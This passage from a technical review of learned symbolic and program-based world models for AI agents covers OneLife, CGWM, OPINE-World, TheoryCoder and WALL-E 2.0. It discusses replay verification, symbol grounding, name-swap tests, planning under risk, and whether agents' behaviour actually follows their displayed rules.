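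Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times with each initial model and counted the repeated runs as part of training. A score of 100 in the table therefore seems to mean that at least one of the three runs succeeded, and that at a success rate of 5 in 9, a single attempt would fail almost half the time.

### OneLife: credit only for laws that made a prediction

Khan and colleagues give OneLife the harder task of learning from a single episode of a survival game, without rewards to guide it and with a player that can die. A language model plays the game with instructions to discover as many of its mechanics as possible. Its only prior information is what is common in the genre, for example that there may be hostile creatures and tools to craft.

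Afterwards, software compares the states before and after each step. For every attribute that changed, it prompts a language model to write a law that explains the change. A fight with a zombie, for example, produces one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement.

Like PoE-World, OneLife then fits the laws' weights by making the recording as probable as possible, but each law counts only towards the predictions it makes. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, this step affects the weights of the laws for player and zombie movement. It doesn't affect the weight of a law about the inventory, because that law made no prediction.

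For a law that did predict an attribute, the product formula determines how hard a recorded step pushes its weight up or down:

push on θᵢ = log φᵢ(v\*) − Σᵥ p(v) log φᵢ(v)

Here v\* is the value that occurred, φᵢ gives the law's probabilities, and p gives the whole model's. The law's weight rises if its log-probability for v\* is higher than its average log-probability for values drawn from p.

Law A from the earlier zombie example assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to left, stay and right, and the combined model assigns 0.72, 0.21 and 0.07. With natural logarithms, the push on law A is +0.40 if the zombie goes left and −1.55 if it goes right, so it takes about four steps to the left to offset one step to the right.

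The main test gives the model 7 to 11 candidates for the next state, only one of which is true. Each false state breaks a rule of the game; for example, the player has crafted a tool without the materials. The model passes if it gives the true state the highest probability. A second measure counts the edits needed to turn the model's predicted state into the true one.

| World model | True state ranked first | Edits needed |
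|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weights fitted as in PoE-World | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

OneLife did best at ranking, but it put the true state first less than one time in five. Its lead over chance is probably smaller than the table suggests, because guessing among 7 to 11 candidates should succeed 9% to 14% of the time, and the random model scored slightly below that range.

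The rows with OneLife's laws show how much the fitting method matters. Fitting the weights with PoE-World's method gave worse results than not fitting them, which Khan and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant programs. OneLife's method improved the ranking but didn't reduce the number of edits, so the weights helped more with recognising valid states than with producing them.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the model can support planning. They wrote two plans for each of three scenarios, simulated both in the learned model and checked whether the better plan also did better in the simulation. In one scenario, the player either makes a pickaxe before mining stone or tries to mine immediately. In another, the player either crafts a sword before fighting zombies or fights immediately. In the third, the player makes several swords, either at one crafting table or with a new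 table for each.

The model ranked the plans correctly all three times, but this is weak evidence, because random guessing would do the same one time in eight. Since people wrote the plans, the test doesn't show whether a planner could use the model to find a good one. The choices were also easy, because the better plan earned at least twice as much as the other in the real game. In the zombie scenario, the model predicted 1.67 units of damage per second for fighting immediately, when the true figure was 1.0. Even if the model had perfectly predicted the result of a third plan that achieved 1.5, it would have ranked that plan below fighting immediately.

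### Newer learners

Several systems from 2026 address weaknesses of these methods. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses code to model the deterministic part of the world and a learned probabilistic model for the random part, with a language model suggesting which variables depend on which. This improved planning in simulations of a coffee shop and a theme park, but someone has to specify in advance which variables are random. *PatchWorld* (2026) optimises executable world models without gradients, whereas PoE-World and OneLife need gradients to fit their weights.

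Other systems use a single program but are more selective about what the language model is given or when it revises the code. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which models Atari games, scores recorded transitions by how informative they are and compresses the chosen ones before the language model writes any code. In *Schema* (2026), the language model never changes and everything the agent learns goes into revisions of the program, so people can inspect and replay each change.

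*OPINE-World* (2026) extends WorldCoder and targets ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. It keeps tentative ideas about objects in ordinary language until they are firm enough to turn into Python. It stores each new observation and repairs the program when an observation contradicts it. It also tracks uncertainty about the effect of each action on each type of object, because a program that fits every stored observation could still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

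These systems work in such different environments that their results don't give a simple ranking.

### What a fit to past data leaves open

Most of these learners rely on some form of replay verification, in which they run recorded actions through the world model and compare its predictions with what happened. A perfect result shows that the model agrees with the recordings, but its value as evidence about other situations depends on where the recordings came from.

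*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines code world models of games. A language model receives a game's rules and recordings of random play, writes a program, and corrects the program until it predicts every sampled transition or the budget runs out. The standard procedure uses the same recordings in every round of correction, so the final score isn't an independent test. Aguilar Martín argues that accuracy on random play is also the wrong measure of whether a model is good enough to play with, because a competent player soon reaches positions that random play hardly ever reaches.

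In the Pong tests of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, all the methods predicted frames from random play about equally well. A random player rarely hits the ball, so the frames contained few of the events that distinguish a good model of Pong from a bad one. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted 93% of the moving objects' attributes correctly on the demonstration it had learned from, but only 76% on random frames.

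A learned rule can also lack a condition that was never tested in the recordings. One of OneLife's laws lets the player make a stone pickaxe with one piece of wood and one of stone. It doesn't check for a crafting table, although the better plans in the planning test all use a table to craft tools. If the player only tried this beside a table, the law would fit the recording but still predict that the player can make a pickaxe anywhere. Another law restores health up to a default limit of 20. If the player's health stayed well below 20 during the recording, a limit of 15 or 50 would fit equally well.

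Rules that never conflict in the recordings may also conflict in new situations. Pasula and colleagues' learner ensures that no two specific rules cover the same recorded transition in which something changed, but when rules overlap in a new situation, the prediction comes from the default rule. Pasula and colleagues propose adding such cases to the next training set, which helps only after a case has occurred.

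Rare events are the hardest to learn about. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) extends the concern about checking by samples to continuous worlds, where the model may lack a whole mode of behaviour. In the two-room world, each trip along the direct route includes one move beside the lava, with a 5% chance of slipping. The chance that 20 recorded trips contain no slip is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A learner with only these slip-free recordings could leave out rule 2 and still pass replay verification, and a planner using the learned rules would then choose the direct route.

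The overseer could instead check which slip probabilities 20 clean trips rule out. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only those above about 14%. The direct route is the better choice only if the probability is below 4.1%, and establishing that with the same confidence would take 72 clean trips. Gathering that much evidence in the real room would be dangerous, since at the true rate of 5% an agent would end up in the lava three or four times in 72 trips, on average.

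## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

Replay verification compares the symbols the rules predict with the symbols that software recorded. If the software records a shut door as open and the rules predict an open door, the prediction counts as correct. A perfect score therefore does not measure grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it names. For a predicate such as `door_open`, the grounding is the process that turns a camera image, a screen or a game's memory into true or false.

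### Symbols supplied by hand

In most of the systems described so far, people matched the symbols to what they stand for. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch PoE-World's object detector by hand for each game. Khan and colleagues avoided images by rebuilding the survival game Crafter so that it exposes its full state, and their language model wrote laws about entries that programmers had already named. *OPINE-World* points out that WorldCoder also depends on symbols that somebody supplies.

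In a rebuilt game, the entry for the player's health is the number the game uses, so its grounding can't be wrong. A robot has no such access to its surroundings. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a planner for factory assembly that keeps an explicit record of the objects on the table. In some of the paper's scenarios, the perception software makes a mistake. If it merges two red cubes into one long block, the record contains a single object, and the robot can't follow an instruction to pick up one cube. If there is a banana on the table, the software may match it to the most similar known part, a yellow cylinder, and the robot may damage something by forcing the banana into a slot. Both mistakes can happen even if every rule about cubes and cylinders is true.

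### Learning what the names refer to

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to do the grounding, a design they call Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWM). One of their test environments, Two Rooms, closely resembles the two-room world, but it has no slipping and its layout changes from episode to episode.

CGWM's encoder, a neural network, takes an image and gives each cell a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each of six concepts: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. Its predictor then applies transition rules to these values to get the next state. People write the rules in advance and training doesn't change them, so CGWM learns to recognise what is in the image but not how its world works.

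The encoder is trained to identify what each cell contains without labels for individual cells. Each recorded trajectory has only three yes-or-no labels, for whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava and whether the door ever opened. Training also uses constraints written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". One constraint is that exactly one cell contains the agent. Another is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall or the door.

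Training a network requires quantities that change gradually, so every formula gets a degree of truth as well. If A and B have degrees a and b, then "not A" has degree 1 − a, "A and B" has degree ab, and "if A then B" has degree 1 − a + ab. "Always" works like a long "and" over all the time steps, and "eventually" like a long "or". Training then minimises a loss with four terms:

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λ L_H

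| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_spec | Disagreement between the three labels and the degrees of truth of the statements they label |
| L_cons | Violated constraints: the average of −log(degree of truth) over all of them |
| L_pred | Disagreement between the state that the rules predict and the state that the encoder reads from the next image |
| L_H | Degrees of truth close to 0 or 1 early in training |

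The weight λ starts at 1.5 and falls to zero halfway through training. Without the last term, the encoder tends to converge on an interpretation too early and fail to move away from it.

Three labels per trajectory are enough partly because the pictures are simple. Each cell is a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and the encoder applies the same small network to every block without using the neighbouring blocks, so once it recognises lava in one cell, it can do so in any other. Camera images of a real room would be much harder.

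### Making a rule true by making its condition false

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the encoder can easily satisfy the constraints without learning anything. In the constraint about bumping into walls, for example, suppose the encoder gives the condition a degree of 0.9 and the statement that the next cell is a wall a degree of 0.2. The constraint then has degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Raising the wall's degree to 0.9, as the designers intend, would increase this to 0.91, but lowering the condition's degree to 0.1 instead would increase it to 0.92. If the encoder detects no agent in any cell, the condition is false everywhere and the constraint has degree 1, whatever degrees the encoder gives the walls.

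Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the training signal from reaching the condition. The constraint can then change what the encoder marks as a wall but not what it marks as the agent. Other constraints, such as the one requiring exactly one agent, still affect what the encoder marks as the agent.

They measured concept accuracy with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. It combines the share of cells marked by the encoder that are correct with the share of correct cells that the encoder marked. The table gives averages over ten training runs of 3,200 trajectories each, in the version of Two Rooms with a button, a door and lava. NeSy-MM is an earlier system that samples definite states instead of using degrees of truth. It had the same rules and labels as CGWM. LeWorldModel is a latent dynamics model, which predicts vectors of numbers without assigned meanings.

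| System | Goal, wall, lava and button, from the image | Agent and door, from the image | Agent and door, after 40 simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM without the block on conditions | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| CGWM without L_H | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| LeWorldModel, read with a probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The arithmetic used for "and" and "or" can even affect whether symbols mean what their names say. When Andreoni and colleagues replaced products with minimums and maximums, the score for the agent and the door fell to 0.01, so those symbols barely corresponded to the agent and the door, although their names and readable rules were unchanged.

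The last column is weaker evidence about CGWM than it seems, because in a deterministic world, an agent that starts from a correct state and applies complete, correct rules will stay correct at every later step. LeWorldModel had to learn the dynamics, and its errors accumulated. On a single image, it did just as well as CGWM, so its vectors contained the same information. But extracting that information required a probe, a small additional model trained on the true contents of every cell.

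With only 50 trajectories, CGWM still scored 0.98 for the agent and door after 40 steps, and LeWorldModel scored 0.57.

### Planning with the learned symbols

To plan, CGWM encodes the first image, then searches for a sequence of actions that makes "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible in simulation. LeWorldModel searched for actions with a high predicted reward. In a second environment, Ice Slider, the agent slides in its chosen direction until it hits a rock or the edge.

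| Task | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and door but no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

Both systems solved nearly every layout without a button, door or lava. CGWM solved 96.3% of layouts with lava and an ordinary door. When there was three times as much lava, it solved 88.4% without retraining.

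LeWorldModel had the advantage of receiving a reward signal at every frame and observing the environment again every five actions, while CGWM planned once from the first image. But CGWM had a much bigger advantage because it had the complete rules of the world. For the door that keeps opening and closing, the researchers gave CGWM new transition rules, while LeWorldModel had only what it had learned about ordinary doors. The table therefore mainly shows how much correct rules help an agent with good grounding, and provides little evidence about whether such rules can be learned.

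*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, reports that the original paper had the model reaching about 87% of goals in an environment called TwoRoom. TwoRoom is a different and simpler task, in which a point moves between two rooms through a single door, so the results don't conflict.

Andreoni and colleagues argue that any plan CGWM finds is automatically safe, because under the transition rules lava ends the episode, so a plan through lava can't reach the goal. But the transition rules they print don't include this. The rule for the agent checks only for walls and a shut door, and the statement about lava is among the training constraints. Their planner presumably takes lava into account, since it could hardly solve 88.4% of the layouts with 18 lava cells otherwise. But someone who read only the printed transition rules would conclude that the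 agent can walk across lava unharmed. Even with the right rule, a plan is safe only if the encoder has put the lava in the right cells.

Encouragingly, bad grounding showed up in the training loss. In Ice Slider, seven of the ten runs without L_H satisfied the constraints, and all seven had perfect concept accuracy. The other three got stuck at a high loss, and someone could have detected the failure from this without ever seeing the true contents of the cells.

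Whether the symbols get the right meanings depends on having enough constraints. Andreoni and colleagues warn that with weaker knowledge, the encoder could satisfy every constraint while giving the symbols the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose someone mixed up the labels for reaching the goal and stepping on lava. In Two Rooms, the encoder would learn to mark the lava as the goal, but the loss would stay high because there are six lava cells and the constraints allow only one goal. In the original two-room world, which has one lava cell and one goal, every constraint would hold. The loss would look perfect, but the planner would send the agent into the lava.

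### Symbols that the learner invents

A fixed list of concepts limits what the rules can express, so some learners add their own concepts, which is called predicate invention. For example, Pasula and colleagues' learner could define a block's height in terms of which block rests on which. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses predicate invention in a system that learns rules in logic while the agent acts. The system was tested on Lava Crossing, a grid-world task in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal.

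The agent predicts each next state with its current rules and compares the prediction with what happens. If a predicted change doesn't occur, the system deletes the rules responsible. If an unpredicted change occurs, it builds a rule to explain it from templates such as this one:

```
P(X, Y)  ←  Q(X, Y), R(Y)
```

This means that P holds between X and Y if Q holds between them and Y has property R. When no existing predicate can fill a slot, the system creates a new one and defines it with further templates. It repeats this until every definition rests on predicates that people supplied. If a new definition matches an old one, the system reuses the old predicate.

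After 23 steps, the system had settled on 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. It reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO first did so in episode 129.

The invented predicates have names like p1 and p5. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues explain five of them in a figure: p4 picks out the agent, p3 its neighbourhood and p2 the act of moving, while p1 is the condition for an ordinary move and p5 means moving into lava. The system produced the definitions, but the authors chose which to show and wrote the explanations. They offer the figure as evidence that the predicates match human concepts. The evidence would be stronger if readers who hadn't seen the explanations had interpreted the definitions the same way, ideally all 28 of them.

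Still, p5 is easier to interpret than an unlabelled number inside a neural network, because it has a definition. "Moving into lava" fits the template above:

```
p5(X, Y)  ←  p2(X, Y), lava(Y)
```

A reader can look up p2 in the same way and continue until only supplied predicates remain. So only the supplied names need to be meaningful. If `lava` were true of the wrong cells, p5 would be wrong too. In this system, people encode these basic predicates by hand and assign their types, and Crespo-Fernández and colleagues leave learning them to future work.

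### Signs that the vocabulary is wrong

*OPINE-World* addresses games in which nobody supplies the list of objects or says what the actions do. A language model writes the whole world model in Python, including the code that extracts objects from the screen. A person can therefore read how the symbols are grounded, which isn't possible with CGWM's encoder. When the system learns from the screen alone, it also checks its predictions against the colour of each cell, so it doesn't rely solely on its own symbols.

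To find gaps in its vocabulary, the system keeps a table of what happened to each type of object after each action in each context. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same circumstances should always have the same effect. Suppose that, in the same recorded context, the player moved after six presses of the right arrow and stayed put after four. The description of that context must be missing something. If the system adds a predicate for whether a wall blocks the way, the six cases separate from the four and each group becomes predictable.

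The system measures the mixture with entropy, scaled so that 0 means fully predictable and 1 means completely mixed. A six-to-four split between two possible effects scores about 0.97, ignoring a small correction for limited data. After the new predicate separates the cases, both groups score 0. In the system's diagnostics, the average over the whole table is labelled "ontology error", where an ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist.

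A high score can have several causes. A rule may lack a condition, or one type may include objects that behave differently, such as movable blocks and fixed walls. The software may also have confused two objects between frames, or the outcome may depend on something hidden. Because the score doesn't identify the cause, the system tests whether proposed predicates make outcomes more predictable, and accepts them only if enough data supports them.

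The language model also must not be able to ignore whatever it can't predict. Some games display a timer that changes in ways that can't be predicted from the state, so the program may exclude it from the comparison, but only as a strip at most two cells wide. Without this limit, a program could get a perfect score by excluding the difficult part of the screen.

The system completed 20 of 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with these statistics and 12 without them. Its average efficiency score relative to people was 78.4% with the statistics and 58.2% without. The statistics also guide exploration, so the gain doesn't come only from a better vocabulary. In one game, the version without them failed to model a button properly.

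Low entropy shows that the symbols separate situations that turn out differently, but not that their names are right, since the counts would be the same if the player were called a wall. The table also has no information about objects the agent has never touched.

### How much work the names do

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that this problem undermines much of the case for readable models. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the same code could describe how temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. If random strings replaced the names, the model would behave identically,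 but nobody could tell what it was about.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that reliably responds to trees have learned something about the network. A variable called "tree" needs the same investigation, because its name doesn't guarantee that it tracks trees. He suggests that unlabelled networks may be safer, because they don't give people a false sense of understanding.

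Several commenters thought he went too far. One pointed out that a readable model may need far fewer parts, and that a model with 5 unlabelled parts is easier to interpret than one with 5,000. The commenter added that the difference between a trillion parts and a quadrillion hardly matters, and expected a model capable of general intelligence to be hopelessly large in either form. This reply therefore applies only to small models.

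Another commenter argued that structure has value even without names. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known kind of inference over a large network of probabilities, the commenter said, this would be great progress even if they couldn't name a single variable. Someone who builds such a model directly has that knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument. It also applies to rules, because a reader could still trace which entries affect a prediction if every name were scrambled.

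The most direct challenge was a list of large models that people understand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands all of Unity, but its programmers can find and change the part they need, so size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. But people wrote these programs and named each part knowing its purpose. In PoE-World and OneLife, a language model writes the code and can describe it wrongly, as in the comment on OneLife's idle law for skeletons.

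A symbol's name gives an overseer a specific claim to test, though Wentworth is right that the name proves nothing. Researchers interpreting an unlabelled neuron first have to guess what it might represent. A predicate's name, such as `door_open`, already provides a hypothesis, and checking it may only require looking at the door.

### Swapping two names

The two-room world shows which tests would catch a wrong name. Suppose someone swaps `door_open` and `intact` everywhere, in the program and in the recordings. Three of the functions now look like this:

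```python
def is_free(cell, s):
    return cell not in WALLS and (cell != DOOR or s["intact"])

def press(s):
    return {**s, "intact": True} if s["agent"] == BUTTON else s

def burn(s):
    return {**s, "door_open": False} if s["agent"] in LAVA else s
```

As Wentworth's argument implies, the agent behaves as before and still takes the detour. But the rules now appear to describe an agent that starts out damaged, a button that repairs it, and a door that only an intact agent can fit through. Lava appears to shut the door, after which nothing can move. This account is odd but plausible enough for a game, and an overseer who believed it would mistake a 5% risk of destruction for a 5% risk of a door closing.

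| Check | Reveals the swap? |
|---|---|
| Replay verification | No. Every prediction still matches the recordings. |
| Prove that the agent never reaches the goal without first stepping on the button | No. The statement uses neither name. |
| Prove that the agent never enters the doorway while the door is shut | No. Nothing moves when `door_open` is false, so the statement still holds. |
| Prove that a destroyed agent never moves | Yes. The agent starts with `intact` false and moves anyway. |
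| Compare the symbols with the scene | Only when one is true and the other false. |
| Press the button and see which symbol changes | Yes. The door opens, but `intact` changes. |

Comparing the symbols with the scene is not a reliable way to detect the swap. The 13-move detour passes through 14 states, counting the start. In the first four, the door is shut and the agent is intact, so the swap is visible. In the other ten, starting when the agent steps on the button, both symbols are true and the swap makes no difference. An overseer who checked one of the 14 states at random would have a 10 in 14 chance of missing it.

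If the rules have the right names but the detector swaps the two values, replay verification fails on the first step. The first recorded state marks the agent as destroyed, so the rules predict that it can't move. This reveals the error only if the rules weren't learned from this detector's recordings. A learner that used those recordings would write the swapped program above, which passes.

Larger worlds allow many more swaps, since a state with 100 true-or-false entries contains 4,950 pairs whose names could be switched. Carefully checking one scene rules out every pair whose values differ there, so most swaps are easy to exclude. Swaps between entries that almost always agree are harder to exclude, because an agent's ordinary successful runs may never include a scene where the entries differ. For `door_open` and `intact`, an overseer could stage a scene with a destroyed agent and an open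 door.

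## Planning with the rules, and whether behaviour follows from them

Rules predict what each action would do, but a planner has to choose the action. It compares simulated sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best one. If the result differs from the prediction, the planner plans again from the new state.

Some planners carry out a whole sequence before they check anything. Others plan again after every action, even if nothing has gone wrong.

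### Choosing between two routes

Here is a harder version of the two-room world. The agent, A, has already opened the door and stands in the doorway. The lava is now three cells wide, and a block of wall lies below the corridor.

```
###########
#...#.LLL.#
#...A....G#
#..B#.###.#
#...#.....#
###########
```

The agent now gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for being destroyed and −1 for each move. To keep the sums simple, the total includes every move on the chosen route, even if the lava destroys the agent partway.

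The short route runs straight to the goal in 5 moves, 3 of them from cells beside lava. The long route goes around the wall in 9 moves and never comes beside lava. Under rule 2, each move from a cell beside lava has a 0.05 chance of a slip, so the agent survives the short route with probability 0.95³, or about 0.8574.

```
short route   0.8574 × 100 − 0.1426 × 100 − 5  =  66.5
long route    100 − 9                          =  91
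```

A planner with all four rules therefore takes the long route. Without rule 2, a planner values the short route at 95 and takes it. It then averages 66.5 points, and the lava destroys the agent on about one trip in seven.

An overseer who knows that the floor is slippery could catch this mistake before the agent moves. The plan passes lava, so the overseer would look up what the model predicts for a move beside lava. In the faulty model, only rule 1 applies there, and it predicts that the agent always reaches the next cell. An overseer who didn't know about the slipping would find nothing suspicious in that prediction, because the rule that describes slipping is missing.

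With rule 2, the overseer can calculate the 14% risk of destruction in advance and veto the short route. The overseer can also work out how accurate the rule needs to be. The short route is better only if the chance of a slip is below about 0.7% per move, so the planner would make the same choice whether the rule's estimate was 2% or 10%.

### Searching when outcomes are random

The sums are easy with only two routes to compare, but a robot's planner has far more sequences to compare, and noisy rules give each action several possible outcomes. Pasula and colleagues used a sparse sampling tree. In each state, the planner tries every action, draws a few random outcomes of each from the rules, and repeats this from every outcome. It then works backwards, setting the value of each action to the average over its sampled outcomes and the value of each state to that of its best action.

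Lang and Toussaint point out how quickly such a tree grows. With 10 actions, 4 samples of each and a look-ahead of 4 steps, the planner has to visit 40⁴, or 2,560,000, states to choose a single action. In the two-room world, the planner has to look 9 moves ahead to find the long route to the goal. With 4 actions and 4 samples of each, it would have to visit about 69 billion states unless it merged the many repeated ones.

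A planner that samples outcomes can also miss a risk that its own rules describe. For example, four samples of a move beside lava contain no slip 81% of the time.

Lang and Toussaint tried two alternatives. One is UCT, a method that had already done well in the game of Go. It simulates one episode after another and always tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c √(log n_s / n_{s,a})

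Q is the average return of action a in state s so far, n_s is the number of visits to s, and n_{s,a} is the number of times the planner chose a there. The second term is large for actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. UCT soon concentrates its simulations on actions that look good, which helps to expose their hidden risks. After 30 simulated trips along the short route, the chance that none has included a slip is only about 1%.

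The other alternative is their own algorithm, PRADA, which samples sequences of actions but not their outcomes. Instead, it calculates approximately how probable each fact is after every step. On the short route, the probability that the agent is intact would fall to 0.95, then 0.90, then 0.86. For noise outcomes, PRADA gives every attribute a very small probability of changing, whereas the tree planners assume that the state stays the same.

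FF-Replan reduces computation by ignoring the probabilities. It turns each possible outcome into a separate action with a guaranteed result, so "move right and arrive" and "move right and slip" become two different actions. The planner picks the one that leads to the goal, and if something else happens, it makes a new plan. In the two-room world, it would choose the short route because 5 moves are fewer than 9. Lang and Toussaint credit FF-Replan with impressive results on many of the problem domains in the probabilistic planning competition, but they also cite the argument that it is poorly suited to problems with dead ends. Lava is a dead end because an agent that slips into it is destroyed and can't carry out a new plan.

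### Planning at two levels

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents TheoryCoder, a system that plans in a similar way to people planning a trip. They decide to take the bus first, and work out how to get to the stop later.

At TheoryCoder's upper level, a standard planner, Fast Downward, arranges abstract PDDL operators, such as "move to", into a sequence that leads to the goal. At the lower level, a Python world model predicts the effect of each button press. For each abstract step, a breadth-first search tries longer and longer sequences of presses in this model until one produces the required effect.

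This makes the search much smaller. In the original two-room world, the direct route takes 11 moves, and there are about 4.2 million sequences of that length. An abstract plan could divide the trip into reaching the button (4 moves), the doorway (2) and the goal (5). There are only 256, 16 and 1,024 sequences of those lengths.

TheoryCoder learns only the Python model. People write the operators, the goal and the code that checks whether an abstract fact holds. The system takes up to 10 random actions, then the language model GPT-4o writes a program from the results and a description of the game. If a plan fails, the system compares the predicted and actual transitions, and the language model corrects the program. If that isn't enough, the system tries other abstract actions to gather more evidence.

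Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with o1, a language model designed for harder reasoning, which had to write the plans itself. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into holes, TheoryCoder solved all five levels with a single call to GPT-4o, while o1 solved one level and used 25 calls. In a game with boulders and poisons, TheoryCoder solved all four levels with one call, while o1 solved one level and used 19 calls. People supplied TheoryCoder's abstractions and a search algorithm did the planning, so the results support the combination and not the Python model alone.

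The games were deterministic, so they didn't test how the planner handles risk, which matters for safety. Breadth-first search returns the shortest sequence that works, so it wouldn't take four extra moves to avoid a 14% risk. An overseer would have to read the individual moves to notice this, because the abstract plan, "Go to the button, go to the doorway, go to the goal", is the same for the risky route and the safer one.

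### Errors that grow and errors that planners find

A plan relies on a series of predictions, and one wrong prediction can make later ones wrong too, a problem known as compounding error. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 9-step rollout is entirely right 91% of the time and a 100-step rollout only 37% of the time.

Errors in rules are seldom independent. An incorrect rule tends to give wrong predictions whenever it applies and is harmless otherwise, so a rollout can be accurate for 50 steps and then fail completely. Suppose a faulty rule predicts that the door opens when the agent is only next to the button. Once the agent reaches that position, the model puts it in the right-hand room while the real agent keeps bumping into a shut door. Replanning from the observed state limits the damage, but only if the agent can still undo its mistake.

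Planners also tend to find a model's mistakes, a tendency researchers call model exploitation. A plan can get the top score because it is good or because the model overrates it. Without rule 2, the model of the two-room world is right about every move that starts away from the lava, but the planner still sends the agent past the lava because the model's error makes that route look best.

Random errors cause the same problem. Suppose ten plans are each worth 80, and the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will have an estimate of about 95 on average, or about 112 if there are a thousand such plans. Searching more widely can therefore make the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable.

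WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly, an error that a planner could easily exploit. PoE-World's hard constraints are one way to exclude such impossible scenes. If a planner does exploit an error, for example by having the player fly to the key, readable rules let someone trace that step to the code that permits it.

### From binding rules to optional notes

All this assumes that the planner's choice depends on the rules. Many agents display rules but let a language model choose the actions. The table shows what might happen in four designs if someone deleted rule 2.

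| Design | What chooses the action | Likely effect of deleting rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A planner consults only the rules | A search through simulated sequences | The agent switches to the short route |
| Rules correct a language model | The language model, after hearing any objections | Depends on what the language model already believes about lava |
| Rules reweight a language model's predictions | A language model that receives ranked advice | The ranking changes, but the choice may not |
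| A language model keeps notes | The language model | Possibly none |

A test of behavioural faithfulness has to use an edit that should change the agent's plan. If someone lowered the chance of a slip from 5% to 2%, a perfectly faithful planner would still take the long route, but lowering it to 0.5% should make the planner switch routes.

Good performance can't replace such a test. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) warns that an agent can score well by following a route that works only under the original dynamics. It proposes changing states and actions and checking whether the agent's recorded mechanisms still predict the consequences. This tests whether the record is accurate, but an agent could pass and still ignore the record when it acts.

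An agent's behaviour follows its rules most faithfully when its planner consults only those rules, because nothing else can suggest an action. TheoryCoder comes close to this design. A language model writes its Python code, but search algorithms choose the moves, so a relevant change to the code has to change the plan.

**A language model corrected by rules.** In *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes an action, and a language model also predicts whether the action will succeed. Python rules check the prediction and override it when the two conflict. If the rules predict failure, they return an explanation and a suggestion, and the language model proposes again.

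A language model derives the rules from the agent's own recorded steps. It looks for patterns, for example that making something fails when there is no table nearby, and turns them into code. The system also builds a graph of which items require which materials and a map of where objects are. It then keeps only the rules that correct the language model's mistaken predictions.

In one set of experiments, this pruning left six rules. They are easy to read, but they only correct the language model's predictions, and the rest of the world model is inside the neural network. If the language model already predicted that lava burns, for example, pruning would remove any rule about that.

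The rules are also not fully binding, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as forcing the language model to comply. Their published procedure limits the number of new proposals, and when the agent reaches the limit, it carries out its latest proposal even if the rules predict failure. The rules also predict only success or failure, partly because random events such as weather would make fuller predictions noisy. A move beside lava succeeds 19 times out of 20, so a rule of this kind would probably allow it.

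WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of 134 household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld. The previous version completed 95%, and Zhou and colleagues cite 91% for people. They also used Mars, a set of survival worlds with altered rules (cows may shoot arrows, for example), to test the system with parts removed or changed. The reward in Mars mostly counts achievements, and the score gives more weight to rare ones.

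| Version of the agent in Mars | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no world model | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| Second language model as world model, no rules | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt, no world model | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| Rules correct the world model (WALL-E 2.0) | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| The same without pruning | 1.5 | 1.6% |

Deleting the learned rules, graph and map cut the reward from 6.7 to 3.8, so the agent's behaviour depended on them. Keeping the noisy and conflicting rules cut it to 1.5, lower than with no rules at all, so the agent evidently followed bad rules as well as good ones. But total reward doesn't show whether a particular action followed from a particular rule, which an overseer would often want to know.

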